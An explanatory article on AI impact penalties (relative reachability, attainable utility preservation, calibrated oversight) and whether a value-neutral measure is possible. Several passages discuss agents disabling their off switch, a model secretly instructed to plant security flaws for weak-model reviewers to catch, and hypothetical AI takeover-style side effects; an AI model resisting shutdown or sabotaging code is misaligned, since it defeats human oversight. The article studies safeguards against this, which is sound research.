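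The choice of formula can greatly change the penalty. Suppose the list has 30 yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no if the AI is off. There are about a billion combinations, so each has a probability of about one in a billion. If the AI takes complete control of ten features and leaves the other 20 to chance, each combination that remains possible has a probability of about one in a million, so R is only about 0.000001. Adding up all the differences and halving the total would give 0.999, close to the maximum of 1. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum could work, and one seems essential when the list of features is long.

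They also suggest comparing the expected values of many different utility functions with the AI on and off. Attainable utility preservation, described below, is based on a similar idea.

### Relative reachability

Another approach measures what the agent can still do after it acts. Some earlier methods checked only whether it could return to the baseline state. Breaking one vase makes that impossible, so breaking a hundred carries the same penalty, and an agent that has broken one has no reason to spare the rest.

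Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability instead counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d = (1/N) × Σ max( reach(baseline, s) − reach(current, s), 0 ).

The sum runs over all N states s. In the simplest version, reach(x, s) is the highest probability with which the agent could ever get from x to s. A discounted version assigns lower values to states that take longer to reach. The "max" means the agent is penalised for losing options but not rewarded for gaining them.

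In a simple example, a robot's goal is two steps away, and a vase stands on the square in between. The robot will break the vase if it steps there. A detour round the vase takes three steps. The world has nine possible states: four with the vase intact, when the robot can be on any square except the vase's, and five with it broken. If the robot steps onto the vase, it can no longer reach the four intact states, so d is 4/9, or 0.44. The first step of the detour leaves every state reachable, so d is 0.

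Under this measure, the penalty rises with each broken vase, but by less each time. In a room with 100 vases, breaking one puts half of all combinations of broken and intact vases out of reach. Breaking two raises this to three-quarters, and breaking ten raises it to 99.9%, so breaking the remaining 90 adds almost nothing to the penalty. An exact calculation also has to consider every pair of states, which means a trillion pairs for a world with a million states.

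### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* bases the penalty on goals instead of states. In attainable utility preservation (AUP), designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function, and penalise the agent for changing its ability to achieve them. The goals needn't include what people want. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli reason that many goals depend on the same things. For example, spilled paint hinders every goal that needs a clean factory floor, and a broken machine makes it harder to produce anything the machine could have made. An agent that preserves its ability to achieve arbitrary goals will therefore often preserve its ability to achieve the right one, so designers can correct its objective later.

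Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal, with later rewards discounted. If ∅ is the no-op action, then

penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |.

To stop the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, the designers divide it by a scale, Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), which is the agent's total ability to achieve the goals if it does nothing for a step. The agent then maximises

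R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s).

To compute the penalty for the robot and the vase, suppose there are three auxiliary goals. The first gives 1 point for each step the vase is intact, the second for each step the robot is on its starting square, and the third for each step the robot is on the goal square. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a point at every step forever is worth 10. The steps continue after the robot reaches its goal.

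| First action | Q for "vase intact" | Q for "at start" | Q for "at goal" | Penalty | Penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 7.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Begin the detour | 10 | 9.1 | 7.29 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Step onto the vase | 1 | 9.1 | 8.1 | 10.71 | 0.39 |

If the robot steps onto the vase, it collects 1 point for the current step and can never earn another for an intact vase, so it loses 9 of the 10 points. Both moves take it off its starting square, so it loses 0.9 points because it needs a step to get back. Stepping onto the vase also brings it closer to the goal square, which *improves* its ability to achieve the third goal by 0.81. AUP penalises this change too.

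Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli penalise an agent for becoming more capable, as well as less capable, to discourage it from disabling its off switch. If an agent expects people to switch it off, doing nothing will leave it unable to achieve any goal. Disabling the switch would preserve its abilities, which counts as an increase compared with doing nothing. A penalty on decreases alone would therefore not apply when the agent resists correction in this way.

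One of the auxiliary goals in this example is about the vase, but a random goal would often work too, without anyone knowing in advance that the vase matters. Suppose a goal gives each of the nine states a random reward. There is a 4 in 9 chance that the vase is intact in the state with the highest reward, and breaking the vase would then put that state permanently out of reach. With five random goals, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is about 95%. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli similarly found that five random goals were enough to prevent a side effect in one of their test worlds.

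### Results in gridworlds

The researchers tested AUP in five small grids, each designed to expose one kind of failure. The agent could push a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or block a pallet on its way to a person. The standard settings were 30 random auxiliary goals and a λ of 0.67. The researchers also varied the design choices one at a time.

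| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, no look-ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
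| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

As expected, the starting-state baseline caused clinginess and the inaction baseline caused offsetting. The version with no look-ahead failed on the off switch because an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step. If a goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, then with the researchers' discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points and disabling it one step later is worth 249. The penalty is the difference between the two, so it is 1 instead of 250.

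The researchers attribute the gap between relative reachability and AUP in the table to relative reachability's baseline and to its penalising only decreases. They expected it to pass all five tests if it used their choices. Krakovna and colleagues' experiments support part of this. With the stepwise baseline, both measures did well in the tests with the sushi, the vase and a box that the agent could push into a corner. With the starting-state baseline, agents using either measure took the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues left the stepwise baseline out of their off-switch test because their implementation couldn't handle it there.

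These worlds have dozens of states and usually one possible side effect each. They can show that a particular design creates a bad incentive, but they are weak evidence that a design will work elsewhere.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test and warned that both AUP and relative reachability needed further research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. Small disturbances can spread unpredictably, and the game has billions of states. An agent earns points by building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. Green patterns do not affect its reward, but the side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

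In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used just one auxiliary goal. They trained a neural network on scenes from random exploration to compress the agent's view into a single number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. They then compared AUP with the same learning algorithm, PPO, trained without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
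|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

Surprisingly, the AUP penalty sometimes raised the task reward. The researchers suggest that it may have acted as a hint that sped up learning. They also tried a simple penalty on any difference from the starting state. On the three tasks where nothing moved by itself, the agent with the simple penalty caused as few side effects as the AUP agent, or fewer, but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned nothing.

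AUP's benefits varied a lot. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same settings gave just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 28%. AUP helped much less on three of the four tasks when a random compression of the screen replaced the trained network. In the gridworlds, extra auxiliary goals had reduced side effects without harming performance, but the results with four and eight goals in SafeLife surprised the researchers, who couldn't explain them. The main tests used the same levels as training, and the penalty did nothing to prevent damage while the agents were still learning. Still, the experiment shows that AUP can work in a world far too large for an exact calculation.

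### When λ is too low or too high

The right λ depends on the task, the reward and the deviation measure. For the robot and the vase, suppose that reaching the goal earns 1 point, discounted by 0.9 for each step of delay. Adding the AUP penalties over each route gives the following totals:

- straight through the vase: 0.90 − 0.49λ
- round the vase: 0.81 − 0.12λ
- doing nothing: 0.

If λ is below about 0.24, the robot breaks the vase to save a step. If λ is above about 6.8, it never moves. At any value in between, it goes round the vase. This range is wide because the detour is short and the vase is the only thing the robot can damage.

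The range can be much narrower. In the AUP gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer achieve any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore exactly 1. The reward was also 1, so an agent with a λ above 1 never finished the task. In SafeLife, the agent became more cautious when its final λ rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and at higher values it stopped moving.

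In chaotic surroundings there may be no good value of λ. If every movement changes the weather a little, and the impact measure doesn't distinguish this from serious damage, a high λ prevents the agent from moving and a low one permits the damage. Lindner and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting the detailed consequences of their actions.

If the objective has no maximum, a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty for any impact, whatever fixed value λ has. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore recommend an objective with a maximum that the AI can easily get close to, and a penalty with no maximum. If the objective can't exceed 1 and λ is 0.1, for example, no plan with an impact above 10 can beat doing nothing, which scores zero.

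λ also has a useful interpretation as a price. For a suitable λ, maximising the reward minus the penalty gives the same behaviour as maximising the reward under a fixed cap on impact. Designers may find it easier to say how much impact they would tolerate than to say how many points a unit of impact is worth. They would still need to understand the units of the measure, and few people have a view about how many points of attainable utility a factory robot should be allowed to change.

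Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli suggest that this reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. Lindner and colleagues reply that this method can skip the useful range. If that range runs from 0.42 to 0.48 and the designers lower λ by 0.1 at a time, the agent does nothing at 0.5 and causes harm at 0.4. Smaller steps make this less likely but can't rule it out, since nobody knows the width of the range beforehand. Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that the range could be very small and hard to find safely.

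In experiments, researchers can choose the weight of an impact penalty by testing which value works best. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 in each simulated world and kept the one that scored best on a measure of what the designers wanted, which was hidden from the agent. Designers of a real system can't choose the weight this way because they have no such measure.

### Calibrating λ while the system runs

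A more recent method adjusts λ in response to mistakes. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, call it Calibrated Collective Oversight. They keep the form of the AUP penalty but replace its value functions with any scores that other systems, or "overseers", can give to an action. An overseer might be a small language model that rates computer code from 1 to 10. If qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious default action, then

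Δ(s, a) = Σ | qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀) |,

and the system picks the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a). This makes the method practical for language models, for which nobody can calculate the value of every auxiliary goal. The scores carry the overseers' opinions about what is good, unlike AUP's random goals. But the formula ignores the direction of those opinions. If every overseer rates an action far above the default, it receives the same penalty as one they all rate equally far below.

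After each action, the system learns its loss, ℓ, which is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't (values in between are also possible). It then updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here α is the rate of harm people will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments to λ. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions cancel out one harmful one.

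The guarantee comes from adding up these changes. After T actions, λ has risen by η × (total loss − αT), so the average loss is α plus the rise in λ divided by ηT. Suppose that at some level L or above, the system always chooses the default action, and that the default is harmless. Then λ can't climb past L + η, because at L the harm stops and λ can only fall or stay where it is. If λ starts at λ₀, it follows that

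average loss ≤ α + ( (L − λ₀)/η + 1 ) / T.

This bound holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary chooses. How soon it becomes useful depends on how well the overseers can tell harmful actions from the default. If L is 3, λ starts at zero and η is 0.3, the extra term is 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions and 0.1 after 10,000. If the overseers can barely tell the difference, L might be 100, and the bound after 300 actions is above 100%. If they give a harmful action exactly the same scores as the default, no λ will prevent it.

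The guarantee also requires someone to find out whether each action was harmful. Overman and Bayati show that a limited delay in finding out adds only a temporary error, and that random mistakes average out over time. Systematic mistakes don't average out, so if people overlook a certain kind of harm, the system can keep causing it.

### Tests of the calibrated method

In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each of 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. One solution was minimal and served as the default. The most thorough one had a 50% chance of containing a security flaw, which the researchers had secretly told the model to insert. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each solution alongside four random files from the project.

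For comparison, the last column below shows the share of problems that a system could expect to solve by ignoring the reviewers and choosing at random between the thorough and minimal solutions. The odds are set so that it would deploy the same share of flawed solutions.

| Target (α) | Flawed solutions deployed | Problems solved | Solved by random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal solution | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
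| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flawed solutions stayed close to the target or below it, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence for the controller, but λ would rise until the rate came down even if the reviewers' scores were nearly random. If the reviewers, which are weaker models, could recognise the flaws, the system should solve more problems than random mixing at the same level of risk. It solved between one and four more out of 300, which is weak evidence that they could.

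The results were more encouraging in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games in which players face moral choices. In one game, a target of 15% cut violations from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the average reward was 55.5, against 54.0 with no limit. Random mixing would give a reward of roughly 46, but this comparison is cruder because early choices in the game affect later ones. In a second game, a target of 10% cut violations from 30.0% to 8.2% but reduced the reward by 24%. The default in these games was the action with the fewest violations according to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also counted the violations, so the default was better than most real tasks would offer.

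Overman and Bayati also compared their method with a fixed λ. An agent crossed a grid in which animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, and any step onto an occupied square counted as harm. With a fixed λ of 0.2, the agent waited for up to 33 steps in a row in winter, compared with at most 12 for the calibrated agent. Over longer runs, both caused harm on about 22.5% of steps, but the calibrated agent earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the agent with a fixed λ. A controller that responds to conditions can therefore do better than any one setting if the danger keeps changing.

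The method suits frequent, minor harms better than rare catastrophes, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. The controller lowers λ after every harmless action, so a long run of good behaviour makes the system less cautious until something goes wrong. Designers could prevent this by setting α to zero, so that λ never falls. Even then, with L at 3 and η at 0.3, the guarantee allows as many as 11 harmful actions before λ is high enough to stop them. To prevent the first one, designers would again have to choose a high enough starting λ without feedback.

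## Why a value-neutral impact penalty is hard to define

Besides choosing λ, which sets how much impact counts against the objective, designers must define which changes count as impact. An AI system that paints a car also stirs the air, uses electricity and surprises the car's owner. Designers want the penalty to ignore nearly all of these changes and still catch serious damage. They could sort changes by how much people mind them, but the penalty would then depend on the system's understanding of human values.

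### The case for value-neutrality

An impact penalty is a second layer of protection in case the objective is wrong. Suppose the objective has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, and the penalty has a 10% chance of failing to prevent the resulting harm. If these failures are independent, harm occurs 1% of the time. If both rely on the same model of human values, the failures can coincide, and in the worst case harm occurs 10% of the time, as often as with no penalty.

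Alex Turner made this case in a 2018 list of requirements for impact measures. He added that relying only partly on a system's learned values wouldn't solve the problem, because any error in them would carry over into the measure.

Turner also claimed that building a robust value-sensitive measure would amount to solving alignment. If the measure distinguished good changes from bad ones, a system could use it as an objective, maximise the good changes and so do what people want, with no need for a penalty. He has since withdrawn the list as a way of grading impact measures, though he still aims for a measure that doesn't rely on human values.

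His claim about alignment holds only if the measure ranks good changes as well as bad ones and stays accurate under strong optimisation. A list of 100 toxic chemicals contains some information about what people value, but a system that only tried to avoid releasing them could do nothing forever. A penalty can therefore use a little information about values without a full solution to alignment.

Evan Hubinger argues in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019) that an impact measure would have to cover almost everything people might care about to make up for a faulty objective, and that it is then unclear what the measure would add.

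Proponents of value-neutral measures hope they can be much simpler than a measure of impact on everything people care about. Arbital suggests that "have fewer side effects" may have a simple core that a system could learn from a manageable amount of training. A list of things to protect would be long, and it would not protect something the designers had left out if the system gained the ability to affect it. In *Safe impact measure*, Yudkowsky (2015) proposes using a simple quantity, roughly "impact on everything", as an upper limit on the complicated quantity "impact on everything people care about". He finds it easy to imagine aliens with very different minds inventing a measure that people would also consider safe.

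Limiting the total change a plan causes makes sense in principle, because a plan that changes almost nothing can't change much that people care about. But it is hard to find a measure of total change that isn't enormous for every plan.

### Too many changes to count

The world can vary in a vast number of independent ways, called degrees of freedom, and every action alters many of them. Yudkowsky points out that a one-gram object on Earth pulls the Moon towards it with an acceleration of about 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared. If the penalty counted the particles an action affects, every action would get the same enormous score. Adding up how far the particles move doesn't help, because weather is chaotic and a sneeze can eventually change air movements worldwide.

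According to Arbital, this failure might stay hidden during testing. An early system with a crude model of cause and effect would predict that its actions leave most of the world untouched, so the penalty would seem to work. A more capable version could learn that all its actions affect everything, and the penalty would then stop separating safe plans from dangerous ones.

Designers therefore need a coarser description of the world, but the result depends on which description they choose. Suppose the penalty is an unweighted count of the items that change, and a robot can either stir up a million grains of dust in a storeroom or wipe the only copy of a hospital's allergy records. The records are a one-megabyte file, and wiping it sets all eight million bits to zero. About half are already zero, so about four million change.

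| Items in the description | Penalty for stirring up dust | Penalty for wiping the file |
|---|---|---|
| Every grain of dust, every file | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| The dust level in each room, every bit of every file | 1 | 4,000,000 |
| The dust level in each room, every file | 1 | 1 |

The events are the same in every row. With the first description, the robot would rather wipe the records than raise dust. The second description reverses that preference, and the third produces a tie. In his 2018 list, Turner required a measure to give roughly the same answer however the system represents the world, and a simple count fails this test. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), he argues that an event must change something physically to have an impact, but that many physical changes have no impact.

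The designers could multiply the file's score by ten million, but they would be doing so because patients might die without it, which is a value judgement. Using whichever description predicts the world most efficiently would avoid relying on values, but that description might not give the most weight to the things people care about. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced system might change its own description to make better predictions, and its designers would then lose control over how finely it divides up the world. A penalty on elapsed time avoids the choice of description, because time is a single number.

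The same problem arises with quantities that engineers already measure. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the total mass of its waste. Suppose one reaction releases 10 tonnes of harmless oxygen, another releases 6 tonnes of poison, and both earn 100 points. With a penalty of λ points per tonne, the totals are 100 − 10λ and 100 − 6λ. Raising λ never makes the system choose the oxygen, because it prefers the poison until λ reaches about 16.7 and then shuts the plant down. The penalty can also discourage improvements. If the system found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, people would want it to do so, but the removal would also count as impact.

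Even a sensible list of coarse variables can give the system a reason to control those variables. One commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* predicted that an AI system would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out its own butterfly effects and return the world to its expected path. Weighting some variables more than others wouldn't remove this incentive.

Armstrong and Levinstein's method compares probabilities rather than actual outcomes, so effects that nobody can predict don't count. But a question raised on Arbital is whether such a rule would let a system release poison as long as it couldn't predict who would be hurt. Suppose the poison will kill one unknown person in a city of a million. Each resident's risk of death rises by one in a million, but the expected number of deaths rises by one. The penalty depends on whether the designers' list of variables includes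 total deaths or only whether each resident dies.

### The house that nobody may enter

Even with a complete description of the world, a penalty on all effects would also penalise the ones people want. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that builds a house for a homeless family. It shouldn't tear down nearby houses for materials, but the family should be able to move in and improve their lives. Their move will affect their careers and the local economy for years. Because the penalty counts these effects against the plan, the system can reduce it by building the house and keeping the family out.

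Suppose the finished house earns 100 points and λ is 1. The table compares a penalty on all effects with one that exempts the later effects of the finished house.

| Plan | Effects of building | Later effects of the house | Total with all effects penalised | Total with later effects exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound house, family moves in | 10 | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Sound house, family locked out | 11 | 0 | 89 | 89 |
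| Flimsy house, family moves in | 6 | 60 | 34 | 94 |

If the penalty covers all effects, the plan that locks the family out gets the highest total. Changing the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't help, because a sound house earns the same reward whether or not the family can get in, and locking them out always has the smaller penalty. If λ is high enough, the system builds nothing.

The designers could add a reward for the family living in the house, but other tasks have far more consequences to list. Arbital gives the example of a system that cures cancer and then keeps the world's death rate at its old level, because a fall in deaths would count as impact. Lindner and colleagues note that rewarding every intended consequence is possible only for simple tasks.

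Taylor and colleagues suggest using causation to separate the effects. The penalty would exempt effects caused by achieving the goal, such as the family having somewhere to live, but still count effects that arise along the way, such as the loss of a neighbour's walls. In the table, letting the family in then scores 90 and locking them out scores 89. But the penalty also exempts the eventual collapse of a badly built house. The flimsy house is cheaper to build, so it now scores highest, at 94.

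Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that exempting a goal's consequences from the penalty matches people's intentions only imperfectly. They point out that the exemption covers the collapse of a finished house, which nobody wants, and leaves out spending money on materials, which people accept. The exemption is still an improvement, because it removes the incentive to defeat the purpose of the task. But the penalty then stops protecting people once the task is complete, and a harmful design may do all its damage after that.

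Lindner and colleagues propose a related causal rule, under which the system must not interfere with the consequences of reaching its goal but may undo its other effects. For example, it could close a door it had opened on the way to its goal, but it couldn't lock the family out. The rule requires a causal map of the environment and a task with a definite end. They leave open how to extend it to tasks that earn reward continuously, such as running a factory.

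Arbital considers exempting only the consequences that most ways of completing a task have in common. For example, most ways of painting a car pink let people see that it is pink, and few involve self-replicating paint. Most ways of building a house let a family move in, and few end in collapse, so this rule would exclude the flimsy house without asking what anyone values. However, someone has to decide how to count the ways of doing a task, and the count may depend on the description, as it did with the dust. A typical consequence may also be bad. If most ways of shutting down a nuclear power station released a little radioactivity, the rule would exempt that release, although people would want the system to prevent it.

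### Objectivity, safety and usefulness

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah has argued that the problem extends beyond any one formula. Commenting on Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), which introduced an early version of AUP, he wrote that it is "hard to satisfy the conjunction of three desiderata". The measure should not depend on human values (objectivity), should prevent every catastrophic plan (safety), and should still allow the AI to do something useful.

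Any two of these properties are easy to achieve together. A penalty high enough to block every action is objective and safe, but the system does nothing. With no penalty, the system can be useful without any information about values, but nothing makes it safe. A system that understood human values perfectly could be safe and useful, but it wouldn't be objective.

Shah's example of a useless measure was a penalty of 1.01 for every action except doing nothing. In Turner's 2018 version, a penalty above 1 rules out any action, so an agent with this measure would never act. The measure would still meet nearly all of Turner's requirements for an impact measure, because none of them directly required the agent to be able to do anything.

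Shah suggested a harder test, in which an agent designs a robot to care for elderly people. He expected AUP either to prevent the agent from doing this or to permit a catastrophic plan under some other objective. A good design could change many lives, but it might also teach people something that helps them build a dangerous AI system. He thought an impact measure would need information about values to permit the first effect while preventing the second.

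Turner replied that people had wrongly declared such problems insoluble before, and that it is often hard to distinguish "it can't be done" from "I don't see how to do it". Shah agreed that he hadn't proved his claim and restated it as a demand that anyone proposing a measure explain why the argument doesn't apply to it. That seems reasonable, since a measure that passes a few tests may still fail to separate good effects from bad ones in untested situations.

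### What AUP needs from its designers

AUP, which penalises changes in an agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals, is the most developed answer to this challenge. Its inputs are those goals, the null action, the discount on later rewards, and the penalty's weight, λ. An agent can compute the penalty from these inputs without information about human values, so AUP is value-neutral in the sense used here. It is less clear whether designers can choose good inputs without that information.

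The auxiliary goals in *Towards a New Impact Measure* include every goal that a computer program can express, so nobody has to select any. But some of these goals are contrived, such as one that awards a point only if the agent's first action is to press a certain button. One commenter on the post pointed out that any action other than doing nothing changes how attainable some goal of this kind is. Every such action therefore has some impact, and the size of that impact depends on how much weight each goal gets. Designers could give more weight to goals with shorter programs, but a program's length depends on the programming language.

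In practice, researchers use a small number of auxiliary goals, and the penalty can miss a catastrophe if those goals are badly chosen. Another commenter thought that the method "seems to depend crucially on having a good set of utilities", and imagined a subagent that kills everyone and replaces them with robots that behave as people would have. If the auxiliary goals all concerned only outward human behaviour, this replacement could leave them all as attainable as before.

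AUP does improve on a simple count of changes, because stirring up dust barely affects what an agent can achieve later, whereas wiping a power station's software hinders many goals. In *Value Impact* (2019), Turner gives a meteor strike as an example of an event that matters to nearly everyone nearby, whatever their aims, because even creatures who care only about hoarding pebbles must be alive to do it.

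Many things that people value have few other uses. Deleting the only copy of a family's photographs makes it harder to achieve goals that involve the photographs, but hardly any others. If each auxiliary goal concerns one file chosen at random from a million, the chance that any of 30 goals involves a particular photograph is about 0.003%. AUP is therefore better suited to protecting things that serve many purposes than things people value for their own sake.

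The null action, "doing nothing", has an obvious meaning in a small grid, but Victoria Krakovna, lead author of the work on relative reachability, said in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research, that it isn't well defined in the real world. Suppose an AI system handles a company's payroll. If doing nothing means sending no instructions, paying 500 employees counts as a change to 500 bank accounts, but if it means repeating last month's payments, not paying them counts as the change. The designers will probably choose the second definition because they know people expect their wages.

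The comparison with doing nothing can also fail when several systems share a task. Arbital describes two AI systems, each of which would take over all the work if the other stopped. Each predicts that the result would be almost the same without it, so each measures its own impact as close to zero, no matter how much the two systems together change the world.

The designers of an impact penalty must decide how much to protect the future, which mathematics alone can't settle. The AUP gridworlds used a discount factor of 0.996 per step. If each step were one day, a permanent loss beginning in five years would count only about 0.07% as much as the same loss beginning today. The 2018 version of AUP instead used a fixed horizon and ignored what the agent could achieve after it.

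The 2018 version measures impact in units of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, and gives the agent a budget of N units. This ties the penalty to something concrete, but the designers still have to decide how many paperclips' worth of disruption to allow for a task. Lindner and colleagues quote a suggestion by Turner and his co-authors that λ loosely expresses how wrong the designers believe the reward might be. On that reading, choosing λ means judging how well the objective matches human values, even though λ is a single number.

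All four choices benefit from human judgement, but this doesn't defeat the purpose of AUP. Neutrality was meant to keep the penalty from failing because the *system* has misunderstood people. If engineers fix the null action in advance, a later error in the system's model of human values can't change it. The engineers can also make mistakes, but not necessarily the same ones as the system.

### Two ways round Shah's objection

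Looking back on the 2018 post, Turner described the simpler idea of penalising the agent for becoming more able to achieve its *own* objective, which removes the need to choose auxiliary goals. He now considers power-seeking the worst part of goal-directed behaviour, because an agent without an "evil" objective seems to have a reason to hurt people only if this makes it more able to achieve its goals. He writes that penalising gains in power "doesn't require knowing anything about human values in particular".

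This version answers the challenge by guarding against fewer kinds of harm. It doesn't discourage a robot from breaking a vase or deleting some photographs, because the robot usually gains no power by doing so. The penalty could still be extremely valuable if an AI system nearly always has to gain power before it can cause a catastrophe. But an agent that already has enough power to do great harm might do it without gaining any more.

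AUP can also respond to human values without representing them directly. Suppose there is a 30% chance that people would switch an agent off if it wiped the hospital's records, and no chance if it did nothing. Wiping the records would then reduce the agent's expected achievement on every auxiliary goal by about 30%, for a scaled penalty of 0.3, close to the 0.39 that the robot incurred for stepping onto the vase. Wiping a worthless file of the same size would carry no such penalty, because nobody would object.

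Turner hoped that this effect would be fairly strong. Shah replied that if AUP relied heavily on it, he would regard AUP as a way of learning values rather than as an impact measure. He also worried that almost any useful action might make people slightly more likely to switch the agent off, in which case the penalty could stop it from acting at all. Because the penalty depends on people's reactions, it may also be much smaller for harm they are unlikely to discover. And it fails if the agent wrongly predicts what people will object to, which is the kind of failure a value-neutral measure was supposed to avoid.

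### Putting some values back in

On AXRP, Krakovna agreed with Shah that an impact measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful, but she didn't think this mattered much. She describes research on side effects as "minimalistic value alignment". A general rule such as "have a low impact" might be easier to specify than people's complicated values, and could still prevent the worst outcomes. Designers could include preferences in the features the measure uses, or in the weights it gives to different options.

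One objection is that a system able to learn those preferences could learn the whole objective instead. Krakovna is unsure how much easier it is to learn only the preferences, but she suggests that a separate impact term would be easier for people to interpret. For example, a designer could check whether the hospital's records have a high weight without understanding the rest of the objective.

Some of the necessary information may already be visible in the world. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), as Lindner and colleagues describe it, assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, and infers what they care about from those surroundings. Suppose a vase has stood in a busy corridor for a year, and the chance of someone breaking it on any given day is 2% if nobody cares about it and 0.1% if people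 take care. The vase would survive the year 0.06% of the time in the first case and 69% in the second. A system that initially considered the two cases equally likely should now be more than 99.9% confident that people have been taking care.

Inferring what people want from the current state of the world depends on knowing what they could have done. A disease can last for centuries without anyone wanting it, and a mountain may be intact only because nobody could move it. The method also can't reveal much about things that didn't exist until the AI system made them. It is better at identifying what to leave alone, which is still most of what an impact penalty needs.

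Another way to add values is to ask people. Arbital suggests that a measure could list a plan's largest effects for human operators to approve or reject. For the house, they might approve of the family moving in and reject both the use of a neighbour's walls and the eventual collapse. The measure would only have to list every important effect, and the operators would supply the values. Arbital also suggests that each task may have only a few good consequences to approve. After a cure for cancer, for instance, people would feel healthier and the population would grow.

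Having operators review a list of effects seems the most practical use for an imperfect measure, but the list still depends on how the measure describes the world. If it counts grains of dust, a wiped file may be too far down the list for anyone to read about it. Operators might also approve an effect by mistake, and Arbital warns that a system could have an incentive to seek out effects they would wrongly approve. Yudkowsky also requires that a safe measure raise few enough false alarms that some plans still count as low-impact.

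These proposals use information about values, but they may still add protection. In the earlier example, the objective has a 10% chance of being badly wrong. If the penalty fails in 40% of those cases because its evidence about values partly overlaps with the objective's, harm gets through 4% of the time. That is worse than the 1% achieved by independent layers, but much better than 10%. Designers therefore benefit from drawing the penalty's information from a different source than the objective's, even if they can't make the penalty value-neutral.

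### Hubinger's other meaning of neutrality

Hubinger uses "value-neutral" to describe an optimisation procedure that would serve all objectives equally well, not a way to measure impact without knowing what people value. He worries that AI systems might be better at pursuing aims that are easy to specify, such as profit, than at pursuing others. Even systems that were trying to help would then shift resources towards the easily specified aims.

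Let Vᵢ(p) be how well policy p serves objective i, and let pᵢ be the policy that the procedure produces when someone gives it that objective. If ∅ is a policy of doing nothing, Hubinger's measure is the standard deviation, across all the objectives, of

Vᵢ(pᵢ) − Vᵢ(∅).

In Hubinger's sense, a procedure is more neutral when the standard deviation of its improvements across objectives is lower. If a procedure improves results by 10 points for each of three objectives, the standard deviation is zero. If another improves them by 10, 10 and 1 points, the standard deviation is about 4.2. The first procedure is more neutral, but its average effect is larger, at 10 points instead of 7. A perfectly neutral procedure can therefore have an enormous impact.

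He adapted the formula from AUP, replacing the average size of the changes in attainable utility with their standard deviation, which measures how unequal they are. One commenter objected that some objectives are harder to advance than others. Any good procedure can help someone make paperclips, but none can help them build a perpetual motion machine, so even a fair procedure would have a high standard deviation. The measure would need some adjustment for what is possible. It also wouldn't determine which side effects a penalty should count, so it doesn't solve the problem of the house or the hospital's records.

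### Impossibility, trade-off or unsolved problem

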